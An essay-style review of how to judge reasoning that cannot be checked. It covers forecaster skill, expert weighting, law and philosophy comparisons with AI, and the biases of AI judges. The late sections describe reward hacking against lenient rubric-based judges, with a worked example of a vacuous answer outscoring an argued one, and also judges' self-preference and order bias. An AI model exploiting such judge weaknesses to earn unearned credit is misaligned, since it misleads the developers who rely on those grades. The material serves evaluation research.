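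| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the chance of disease after a positive test | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Choose the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Decline a test that couldn't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Choose the facts that best reveal who sent a message | 41% | 36% | 32% |

The differences in the last row could be due to chance. When superforecasters got a probability problem wrong, they were usually as far off as other people who got it wrong. This suggests that their advantage came from more of them knowing the rule, not from better instincts about probability. The regular forecasters in this study had received no training in probability, so training may explain part of the gap.

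Across all participants, the correlations between consistency, discrimination and coherence ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20, so an examiner who knew that Ruth was coherent would learn little about whether she was consistent. But a single score combining the measures correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, or 0.73 and more than 0.8 after correcting for measurement error. Mellers and colleagues conclude that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had supposed.

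The low and high figures are compatible because adding up several weak measures averages out some of their noise. However, the groups compared on the combined score also differ in other ways. The superforecasters all had degrees, and about two thirds had postgraduate ones, while the undergraduates were about 20 years old. Intelligence probably explains some of the connection, since it correlates modestly with both forecasting accuracy and coherence. That matters little to an examiner, because intelligence presumably helps with history too.

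A more serious problem is that every task had either a right answer or a formal standard, so nobody had to weigh conflicting evidence about a question like the cause of a war. Mellers and colleagues note that experts predict better when they get regular, clear feedback, as weather forecasters and bridge players do. A historian gets no such feedback on her main conclusions about why war broke out in 1914. If good judgment needs feedback to develop, it may be weakest on the questions that nobody can check.

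### Cooke's calibration questions

Risk analysts often need estimates that nobody can yet check, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. In the 1980s Roger Cooke developed a method for deciding which experts to rely on. The experts answer the analysts' main questions and about ten calibration questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the calibration questions, or will soon find out, but the experts don't. In one study of food poisoning, analysts asked experts how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200.

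For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analyst then scores the expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is roughly how easily bad luck could explain the expert's misses. An expert whose ranges really did contain the true value 90% of the time would miss three or more out of ten questions 7% of the time, but seven or more only about once in 110,000 times. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they almost never missed. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight in the combined answer, and gives no weight to experts below a cut-off for accuracy.

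Researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions of interest, so they test the method by setting aside some of the calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated the experts' weights from 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. These weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. With more data, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that such weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of 49 studies.

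It won because it gave much narrower ranges. Its average score for statistical accuracy on the questions set aside was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. Someone worried mainly about overconfidence might reasonably prefer to weight the experts equally.

Differences between experts seem to persist from one question to another. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each of 49 studies. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy would have been in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it was in the top 5% in 20.

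Some earlier tests were less favourable. In one, weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and in another, there was no significant difference across 40. Both tests left out one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke consider unfair. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. But if the researcher leaves out one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as credible, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. Weighting then looks bad at predicting the missing tail only because the researcher removed it.

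Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that weighting experts' judgments unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to construct a reliable and valid measure of expertise to base the weights on. In a reply with the same title, Cooke (2015) objected that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on how experts perform. Those data count against the claim that weighting brings no benefit. But the questions set aside to test the weights came from the same lists as the questions used to set them, so Bolger and Rowe can still doubt whether experts who do well on those lists are also better at the questions of interest.

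Skill on checkable questions is better evidence of skill on an uncheckable one when the questions are closely related. For example, an examiner could ask historians of the July 1914 crisis to predict what a newly opened archive will contain, such as how often German generals mentioned British neutrality in their letters. This would test their understanding of the crisis more directly than forecasts about border disputes would.

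### Does coherence predict accuracy?

An examiner who doesn't know any of the answers can still check whether Ruth's probabilities about 1914 fit together, so this coherence would be especially useful if it predicted accuracy. In people it usually predicts accuracy only weakly, although giving coherent people more weight has sometimes greatly improved a group's forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of losing. The two Brier penalties will total 0.52 whether the candidate wins or loses. Changing both forecasts to 50% removes the contradiction and guarantees a slightly lower total of 0.50, but it can make either forecast worse. If the candidate's true chance of winning is 70%, the change moves the first forecast from 10 points too low to 20 points too low.

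In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether coherence predicts accuracy in language models. They asked models sets of logically related questions and measured each inconsistency by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. They then compared the results with the models' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the more consistent models were also more accurate:

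| What the researchers compared with the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency between "A", "B if A" and "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Inconsistency between "A" and "not A" | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten kinds of inconsistency together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check in the top row did best, perhaps because it's harder to pass without understanding the questions. It tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. A model that answered 50% to everything would fail, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. But it would pass the check on "A" and "not A", since those two answers add up to 100%.

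The researchers tested only a small number of models, all from 2024 or earlier, and better models tend to do better at everything. A model's consistency predicted its accuracy only slightly better than its general knowledge did. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of inconsistency, this reduced that inconsistency but did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate or more consistent in other ways.

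Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced its inconsistencies, although it wasn't trained to be consistent. This would explain why accuracy and consistency often go together even though forcing forecasts to agree does little for accuracy. It also means that consistency is a worse sign of accuracy in a model that has been trained to be consistent.

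Studies disagree about how inconsistent models' forecasts still are. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models can already identify which outcomes exclude or imply each other. But a model that can do this can still give conflicting forecasts when it answers each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found many such conflicts in forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search.

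Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions after reading the reasoning behind each one. On new questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced inconsistency by 82–90%, depending on the kind. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers improved the score by only 2.8%. A language model without this training removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts 4% less accurate.

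Some of the improvement came from using more forecasts, since averaging ten attempts at the same question gained 6.6%. But when the smaller model was given the numbers without the reasoning, its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. An inconsistency shows that at least one forecast is wrong, and the reasoning apparently helps to identify which.

### Do good reasons go with good forecasts?

If the quality of someone's written reasoning predicted their accuracy on questions with known outcomes, an examiner would have some grounds for relying on it when outcomes are unknown. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared about 6,600 justifications by the 500 most accurate forecasters in its data with about 6,000 by the 500 least accurate. The most accurate forecasters wrote longer justifications in more complex language, expressed less emotion, and used the first person more often.

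Daniel could copy these features, since they are matters of style. They also distinguished two extreme groups, so they would be less useful for comparing forecasters nearer the middle. The better forecasters' writing was harder to read, so an examiner who takes easy reading as a sign of clear thought could misjudge them.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) searched a much larger collection of 55,463 forecasts with written explanations for particular patterns of reasoning. The forecasters who regularly wrote explanations were slightly more accurate than the average for the same questions. Writing may have helped them think, or more conscientious forecasters may have written more. In nearly all the explanations, the reasons supported the forecast, so an examiner who checked only whether Ruth's reasons supported her conclusion would learn very little.

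The experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives better evidence that written reasons contain useful information, since removing them eliminated most of the improvement. But the smaller model learned to use that information by training on nearly a year of questions with known outcomes. Nobody could train a model this way to recognise good reasons about 1914, so it would have to apply what it learned from other questions.

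### Asking the best forecaster about ethics

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way of getting philosophical answers from AI that relies on skill carrying over from checkable questions to philosophical ones. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought. Developers would train several AIs, each far more capable than any person, to form beliefs in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. Some might trust intuitions about particular cases, and others intuitions about general principles. The developers would test all the AIs on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the ones that did best.

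This comparison would be fairer than the one between superforecasters and undergraduates, who differed in age and education as well as judgment. If the AIs differed only in how they formed beliefs, a gap in their scores would show which method worked better on the test questions.

But philosophy may need different methods, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges. Science may mostly reward simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to start with. Suppose two AIs are identical except that one starts from the intuition that the suffering of distant strangers matters as much as that of neighbours, and the other that it matters less. They would give the same answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, so no test in those subjects could distinguish them.

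Bentham's Bulldog replies that training might also give a superintelligent AI better intuitions. People often misjudge large problems because they can't picture the numbers involved, and an AI might not share this bias. That would help with moral disagreements that come from a recognised mistake. But whether it is a mistake to care more about neighbours is a moral question.

The post also argues that people know some philosophical truths, even though evolution selected them for reproduction and not for philosophy. If general intelligence gave people this knowledge, it might do the same for an AI. But we rely on our own philosophical judgment when we claim to have this knowledge, so the claim can't be independent evidence that our judgment is reliable.

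People know some things they can't check. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of stars that have moved beyond the observable universe, which we are confident still exist. A reader commenting on Forethought's site replied that this confidence comes from physics, which has a great deal of evidence behind it. A tested theory can therefore justify a claim that nobody can test. Ruth's argument about 1914 has this kind of support only in part. She relies on a general claim about how governments respond to warnings, which present-day disputes can test, but also on claims about particular ministers, which they can't. The reader thought the same was true of ethics as of physics, but it's hard to say which tested theory would settle how much strangers matter.

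Bentham's Bulldog admits that the plan might fail, but argues that if success in other subjects can't make an AI good at philosophy, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure its answers were right. Another reader objected that we could at least examine whether the AI's basic philosophical principles seem plausible, and allow for known differences between philosophy and the subjects used for testing. Bentham's Bulldog suggested adding philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. The reader pointed out that someone would still need a method for deciding which answers count as right.

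## What does it show when experts prefer an AI's answer?

When questions in philosophy or law have no agreed answers, researchers can test an AI by asking experts to compare its answers with their colleagues', without telling them who wrote which. Law professors who did this preferred the AI's answer about three times in four.

### Sixteen law professors

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 American professors who teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, ten each about particular cases or statutes, legal doctrines, invented situations and policy. In one invented situation, somebody promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, but revokes the promise through a bullhorn when the swimmers are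 halfway there. The question is whether the winner can still claim the prize.

Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written, and was supposed to spend no more than three minutes on each and do no research. Two Google systems from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

The professors then read pairs of unsigned answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. Ties were not allowed. They made 2,918 comparisons, including some between the two AI systems. When choosing between an AI's answer and a professor's, they chose the AI's 75.33% of the time. Every judge preferred the AI overall, though one did so in only 56% of comparisons. Individual professors' answers beat the AI's between 3% and 51% of the time.

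A win rate measures how often one answer is better, not how much better it is. If every AI answer had been slightly better than its rival, and the judges had always noticed, the AI would have won every time. But the judges could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning, and they flagged 3.53% of the AI's answers and 12.06% of their colleagues'. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so some of the losing answers were seriously bad.

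### Was it the style?

The researchers tried to keep the AI from winning on presentation. They told both systems to avoid bullet points and filler, and to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it. The 50-to-108 range came from the middle half of the sample answers that the professors had submitted with their questions, so a quarter of the samples were shorter than the AI's minimum. If the professors' competing answers were similar in length to the samples, the AI had an advantage, because longer answers tended to win. The researchers estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer than the other, but otherwise alike in style, would win about 65% of the time.

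They also measured six other features, including readability, confident tone and references to legal authority, and used all seven to predict which answer would win. The AI won more often than its style predicted. Harder prose did slightly better than easy prose, so the professors weren't simply choosing whatever was easiest to read.

This makes style a less likely explanation, but the seven measures are crude. They are based on counts of words and sentence features, so they would miss a well-chosen example or a smooth transition between sentences. The judges also worked fast, averaging 45 seconds per comparison in trial runs. That is about as long as most people need to read two 90-word answers once, although the same answers came up in several pairs.

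### Did the professors share a standard?

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, not just their own tastes. When two professors judged the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrines and invented situations.

The researchers compared these figures with a minimum they calculated from Gemini's share of the votes, and took agreement above it as a sign of a shared standard. But agreement can't fall below this minimum, however the judges vote. If four judges split evenly, two of the six pairs agree, which is 33%, while the formula gives a minimum of zero, so judges who tossed coins would appear to share a standard.

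Chance agreement is a better comparison. Two judges who each picked Gemini at random 76% of the time would agree on 0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24 = 63.5% of pairs. With that baseline, kappa is roughly 0.37 for policy questions but below 0.1 for invented situations. So the professors shared a preference for the AI, but on invented situations they agreed little beyond that.

The policy questions also had the least clear answers. The professors labelled eight of the ten invented situations as having a clear answer, but only one of the ten policy questions. Agreement on policy is therefore the study's best evidence for a shared standard of judgment, although a shared taste in prose could also produce it.

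On this evidence, the AI's short answers met the standard these professors apply to each other's. This is a real achievement, since the AI did about as well on questions about policy and invented situations as on questions that mainly tested memory. The models tested are now old. Salinas and colleagues later used an AI judge to rank newer models alongside the professors, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and the professors last.

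However, the study compared the AI with what a professor can write in three minutes, not with the professor's best work. Nobody asked either side a follow-up question, or changed the facts of an invented situation to see whether the answer changed as it should. We therefore don't know, for example, whether Gemini's answer would have changed appropriately if the man with the bullhorn had shouted before anyone dived in. Sixteen of the 60 professors invited took part, and those from the highest-ranked law schools were over-represented.

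### Philosophers marking philosophy

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues ran a similar comparison in philosophy every year from 2023 to 2025. They began with 16 raters, all scholars or students of philosophy fluent in Chinese. Each year, the raters submitted questions they thought would best separate people from machines. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question, and a then-current OpenAI model answered them all. The raters then scored the unsigned answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria they had designed.

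| Year | Model | AI's average | Professors' average | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

The professors' scores also rose, although the same eleven people wrote the answers, so the raters may have become more generous. More generous rating would affect the AI's lead less than its score. In 2025 the AI led on all six criteria, by the most on coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and the least on originality (3.8 to 3.6). On rigour of argument it led by 4.4 to 3.9.

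In interviews, the same raters became more doubtful that AI could do philosophy. Many thought it incapable of originality, yet they had given it the higher score for originality when they didn't know who had written what. One explanation is that the raters were prejudiced and the blind test revealed it. Meng and colleagues suggest instead that the criteria missed what philosophers value, such as a willingness to challenge a question's premises.

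One rater's objection came from questioning the model in 2025. He tried to show that its argument about free will led to an absurdity. According to him, the model either repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. He knew he was talking to a machine, and one conversation proves little, but scoring a finished answer couldn't have revealed this weakness.

The study is small. The professors' average comes from eleven answers a year, while the AI answered every question, so the two averages don't cover the same questions. When the study began, only four of the raters were professors and three were undergraduates, who may find it harder to tell a deep answer from a confident summary. Meng and colleagues describe their statistical analysis as unfinished.

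Editors who receive full-length papers have been much less impressed. In a comment on *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran said he had suspected AI authorship in about a dozen submissions to his journal. Only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee, though he had sent out another before he suspected AI had written it. The papers set up formal systems but never used them, or promised arguments but never gave them. Another philosopher, Daniel Greco, described papers that "go on for pages saying very little".

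This is what performed reasoning looks like in a long paper. A 90-word answer is too short for a model to promise an argument and then fail to give it, so a model could write excellent short answers and poor papers. But Easwaran and Greco could report only on papers they suspected were written by AI, and they might have taken a good AI paper for a person's work.

### Is the author's name evidence?

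The law professors and Meng's raters judged answers without knowing who wrote them. In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, who had worked on the Dennett and trolley experiments, argued that readers should care who wrote a text. Daily Nous quotes his argument at length in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*.

Schwitzgebel accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But readers have limited time and can't check every detail, particularly outside their own field, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve their attention. A good journal's decision to publish a paper provides such evidence. Schwitzgebel thinks an expert's authorship does too, because "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs" and choose their words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. Approving a machine's draft is no substitute, since an expert can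 easily accept a phrase they would never have written. He concludes that philosophy journals should reject AI-written papers but allow some uses of AI.

How much trust a text deserves can depend on who wrote it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of experts' papers are worth studying but only a tenth of AI-written ones are, and that a quick read gives a good impression of 80% of the worthwhile papers and 30% of the rest. A paper that makes a good impression is then worth studying 73% of the time if an expert wrote it, but only 23% of the time if an AI did. If the reader instead checks so carefully that 99% of the worthwhile papers pass and only 1% of the rest do, the figures become 99% and 92%, and it hardly matters who wrote the paper.

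So the argument is strongest for a hurried reader. It also depends on human experts being better than AI, which could change. If AI-written papers were worthwhile more often than experts' papers, knowing that an AI wrote one would count in its favour. Salinas and colleagues' results suggest that AI may already do better than experts on short answers in contract law, while the editors' experience suggests that it didn't yet do better on philosophy papers in mid-2026. Knowing who wrote a text can also mislead readers, as labels did with Queneau's exercises.

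One reader said that when he found a passage by a person hard to follow, he used to trust that it made sense and would be worth the effort, but he did not have that trust in a difficult passage by Claude.

### An argument should stand on its own

Another commenter, Matthew Braham, replied that readers should check a result no matter who produced it. He pointed to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge had recently disproved with a counterexample he found using Claude Fable 5. Mathematicians set about checking the counterexample without first asking whether a machine's result was worth reading.

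Patrick Lin objected that philosophy has no comparable check, and that people using AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. Braham answered that philosophers can check some claims, such as whether Kant's different statements of his moral law are equivalent. That is fair, but no one can check a claim about what a minister would have done in 1914 that way. Readers have to rely more on who made an argument when it is harder to check.

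Dale Miller raised a different problem for Schwitzgebel's conclusion about journals. He argued that an unknown paper on the internet may be worth reading because a competent philosopher wrote it, but if *Ethics* has published it, the author's identity adds little because the journal's approval is already strong evidence that it is worth reading. But editors still have to decide what to publish, and they are among the hurried readers who might want to know who wrote a submission. A commenter replied to Miller that papers vary greatly in quality even in top journals, so a respected author's name is still informative. Miller agreed, but doubted that knowing only that the author was human would help much.

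Greco thinks that journals should publish a good paper even if an AI wrote it, because the paper's value lies in the understanding it gives readers. He said he had not yet seen such a paper. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the journal *Ethics* refuses AI-authored papers because AI tools can't take responsibility for their work. Unlike Schwitzgebel's reason, this one would still apply if AI became better at philosophy than people.

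In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* openly published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein explains that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, like a "heavy-handed supervisor" working with a doctoral student. The journal knew how the article was written and called it an experiment, so its decision to publish wasn't a blind judgment of the article's quality. Readers also can't easily tell how much of the reasoning was Goldstein's. Later that month, the journal banned AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

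### Nobody can check who wrote it

Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel that an expert's choice of words is informative, but objects to making human authorship a condition of publication. An editor who suspects plagiarism can look for the original, but an AI-written text has none, so journals would have to rely on authors' promises and referees' hunches. Alshanetsky fears that this would favour authors whom editors already trust and make it harder to keep peer review anonymous.

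Referees and editors can disagree about whether AI wrote a paper. An associate professor told Daily Nous that after 20 minutes he was completely convinced that AI had written most of a submission, but the journal's editor wasn't. Authors' promises may not help much either. One commenter cited a study in which only 76 of about 75,000 papers disclosed any use of AI.

Software that claims to detect AI writing can give only a rough idea of how much text AI wrote. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, describes an analysis in which the detector Pangram flagged text as AI-written in 25 of 165 law review articles from 2026, about 4.6 times the rate of the year before. It attributed no more than 5% of the words to AI in 16 of the 25, and 64.6% in one. Daily Nous warns referees that such detectors seem to have questionable accuracy, so these figures could be too high or too low. But if they are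 even roughly right, readers can no longer assume that a person chose every word of an article published under a human name.

### A competition for AI philosophy

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore have organised a competition, announced in *AI Philosophy Competition*, to find out how good AI is at philosophy. People could enter up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. An AI had to write most of each essay, although entrants could give it some guidance. The judges are professional philosophers, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Easwaran and Greco. The first prize is $3,000. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

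Entrants also had to submit a report explaining how they produced each essay, and a separate $5,000 is available for creative methods. The reports matter because an essay alone doesn't show how many worse ones the entrant threw away. If only 1% of a model's essays are excellent, somebody who generates 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one, but must then recognise it, which takes philosophical judgment. A person who chose the winning essay from 300 drafts therefore deserves some of the credit for its quality.

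Easwaran reports a similar case from mathematics. Someone working at OpenAI told him of using AI to generate about 1,000 papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. A computer can help to find the correct proofs, but a philosopher with 1,000 essays would have to read them or trust an AI judge to choose.

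One reader of the announcement wondered whether the winning methods would only patch weaknesses that AI companies will soon fix anyway, or would improve AI's philosophy more generally. The reports may help answer this, but the judges will have trouble verifying them because entrants have a reason to hide their own contributions to the work.

The judges also know that every essay is mostly AI-written, and the announcement mentions no human essays for comparison. They may mark the essays down for being machine-written, or praise them for being better than expected. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the judges good but notes that many work in fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. An excellent essay in formal epistemology, which applies logic and probability to questions about belief, wouldn't show that the same model could write well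 about justice.

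## Can AI models grade reasoning that has no answer key?

Few people have time to read 1,000 AI-written philosophy essays, so someone who wants the best ten might have another language model choose them. Developers already use AI judges to compare and train models. These judges match people's preferences fairly well, but they often miss weak reasoning, and their grades become less reliable once a model has been trained to maximize them.

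### From prompt to grade

An AI judge usually works from a prompt, a set of written instructions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) uses a typical one. The model must compare two answers on qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, and ignore their order, their length and the names of the assistants that wrote them. It writes a short explanation, then picks A or B. The prompt has no instructions for telling a deep answer from one that only sounds deep.

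Other prompts ask for a score for a single answer. Unlike a choice between two answers, scores can show that both are bad.

Many judges also use a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question that asks for an introduction to reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding some of its outputs. An answer gains 6 points for explaining the key elements and 3 for a logical structure, and loses 7 for confusing two of those elements. The judge decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then adds up the points and divides by the total available.

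Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) did this for 21 judges. On the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, a judge that agrees with human experts 85% of the time has a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. That correction doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were equally common. The 85% figure also excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest.

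Matching people's preferences is also different from recognising a correct answer. Llama 3.3 ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. On questions in philosophy or policy, researchers can test only whether a model matches people's preferences.

### An empty answer about free buses

Suppose a rubric covers the question of whether a city should make its buses free, and a model answers:

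"Free buses would be a bold step towards a fairer city. Low-income residents would benefit most, though funding will need careful thought. Critics raise valid concerns about crowding, but proper planning can address these. On balance, the city should go ahead."

A lenient judge and a strict one might grade it like this:

| Criterion | Points available | What the answer offers | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
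|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a clear position | 2 | "The city should go ahead" | 2 | 2 |
| Identifies who would gain and who would lose | 3 | Only who would gain | 3 | 0 |
| Explains where the money would come from | 4 | "Careful thought" | 4 | 0 |
| States a serious objection and answers it | 4 | Crowding, and "proper planning" | 4 | 0 |
| Compares free buses with other uses of the money | 5 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
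| Makes a false claim | −4 | Almost no claims that could be false | 0 | 0 |

The lenient judge awards 13 of the 18 points, or 72%, and the strict judge awards 11%. Another answer might argue that the city should keep its fares and use money from parking charges to run buses twice as often, because people who drive complain about the wait and not the price. This answer takes a position, explains where the money would come from and compares two uses of it, but it doesn't discuss who would lose or answer an objection, so it earns 11 points, or 61%. The lenient judge thus ranks the empty answer above the one with an argument.

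In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a lenient AI judge awarded a point that three stronger judges all refused. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as naming the winners but not the losers. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, such as how planning would prevent crowding. In the other 29%, the answer only mentioned the right topic or a related idea, such as funding. A weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as a strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

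### What sways the judges

Early AI judges often preferred whichever answer came first. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. The least biased judge chose one position 50.2% of the time. The most biased, a small model called Qwen 3 8B, did so 69.2% of the time, and it was also almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs again.

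The order of the answers affects recent models' verdicts less than older models'. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers, five judges from 2026 changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. For two older judges, the figures were 37 and 21. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without an explanation. However, order biased all eight, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore it. Asking in both orders and averaging each option's two probabilities removes this bias.

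The length of an answer no longer has a predictable effect on AI judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used only one rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports large differences between models when one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference, Llama 3.3 favoured the longer answer by 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter by 0.12. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five 2026 judges penalised repetitive padding, sometimes so heavily that they chose a worse answer.

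There is less evidence about confident tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident but wrong answers among the known biases, but describes its size only as "variable". The earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues is more informative, because it found that AI judges usually didn't notice when a hedge had been deleted.

Emotional tone affects AI judges' verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues gave judges answers to mathematics and science questions that an older model had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The answers' conclusions stayed the same, but the verdicts often changed, and the 2026 judges were no less affected than the older ones. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, because an angry rewrite with phrases like "for crying out loud" can also be less clear.

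### Do judges favour their own work?

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated these possibilities by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote which. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven rank it 3.2 on average, the bias is 1.2 places.

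All eight judges, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest, favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared with and without a rubric, and was about half as large when the models judged conversations with simulated patients.

The judges may prefer their own answers without recognising them, since telling them who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 places. A simpler explanation is that a model that values thoroughness writes thorough answers and rewards thoroughness in others. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Its judges scored models' selections rather than prose, on a task with no right answer. Without labels, they did not prefer their own selections. But they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores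 to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

Researchers still disagree about how widespread the bias is. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families and found no detectable preference among judges for their own family. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that a model that gets a hard question wrong may also fail to see the error in its answer, and might accept a similar mistake from any other model. Essays may be particularly vulnerable to the bias, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it grew with answer length on tests of medicine and coding.

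Choosing a judge from a different company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove biases that all the models share. A panel of such judges can agree closely and still reward the wrong thing, as in the earlier example of graders who favored polish.

### Six judges and a flat earth

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) compared six leading models of mid-2025 as judges of replies from a debating contest for AI systems. The organisers' annotators and the AI judges both assessed each reply on four standards adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice: how much it contributes (Quantity), its relevance (Relation), its clarity (Manner), and whether it is true and supported by evidence (Quality).

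Correlations between the six AI judges' scores on Quantity, Quality and Relation were generally between 0.65 and 0.91, far higher than those between human readers of student essays. But all six did worst on Quality when the researchers compared them with the annotators. The researchers used F1, which combines the share of a judge's passes that were right with the share of good replies that it passed. On Quality, the judges scored between 0.21 and 0.29 out of 1, below the 0.38 that a judge would have scored by passing every reply.

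Replies that the AI judges passed on Quality were less likely than replies overall to meet the annotators' standard. The annotators thought that 24% of all replies met it, but only 15–18% of those the judges passed. The organisers' simple baseline system met the standard every time, while the best of the six leading models met it 31% of the time. Yet the judges' average scores put all six models above the baseline.

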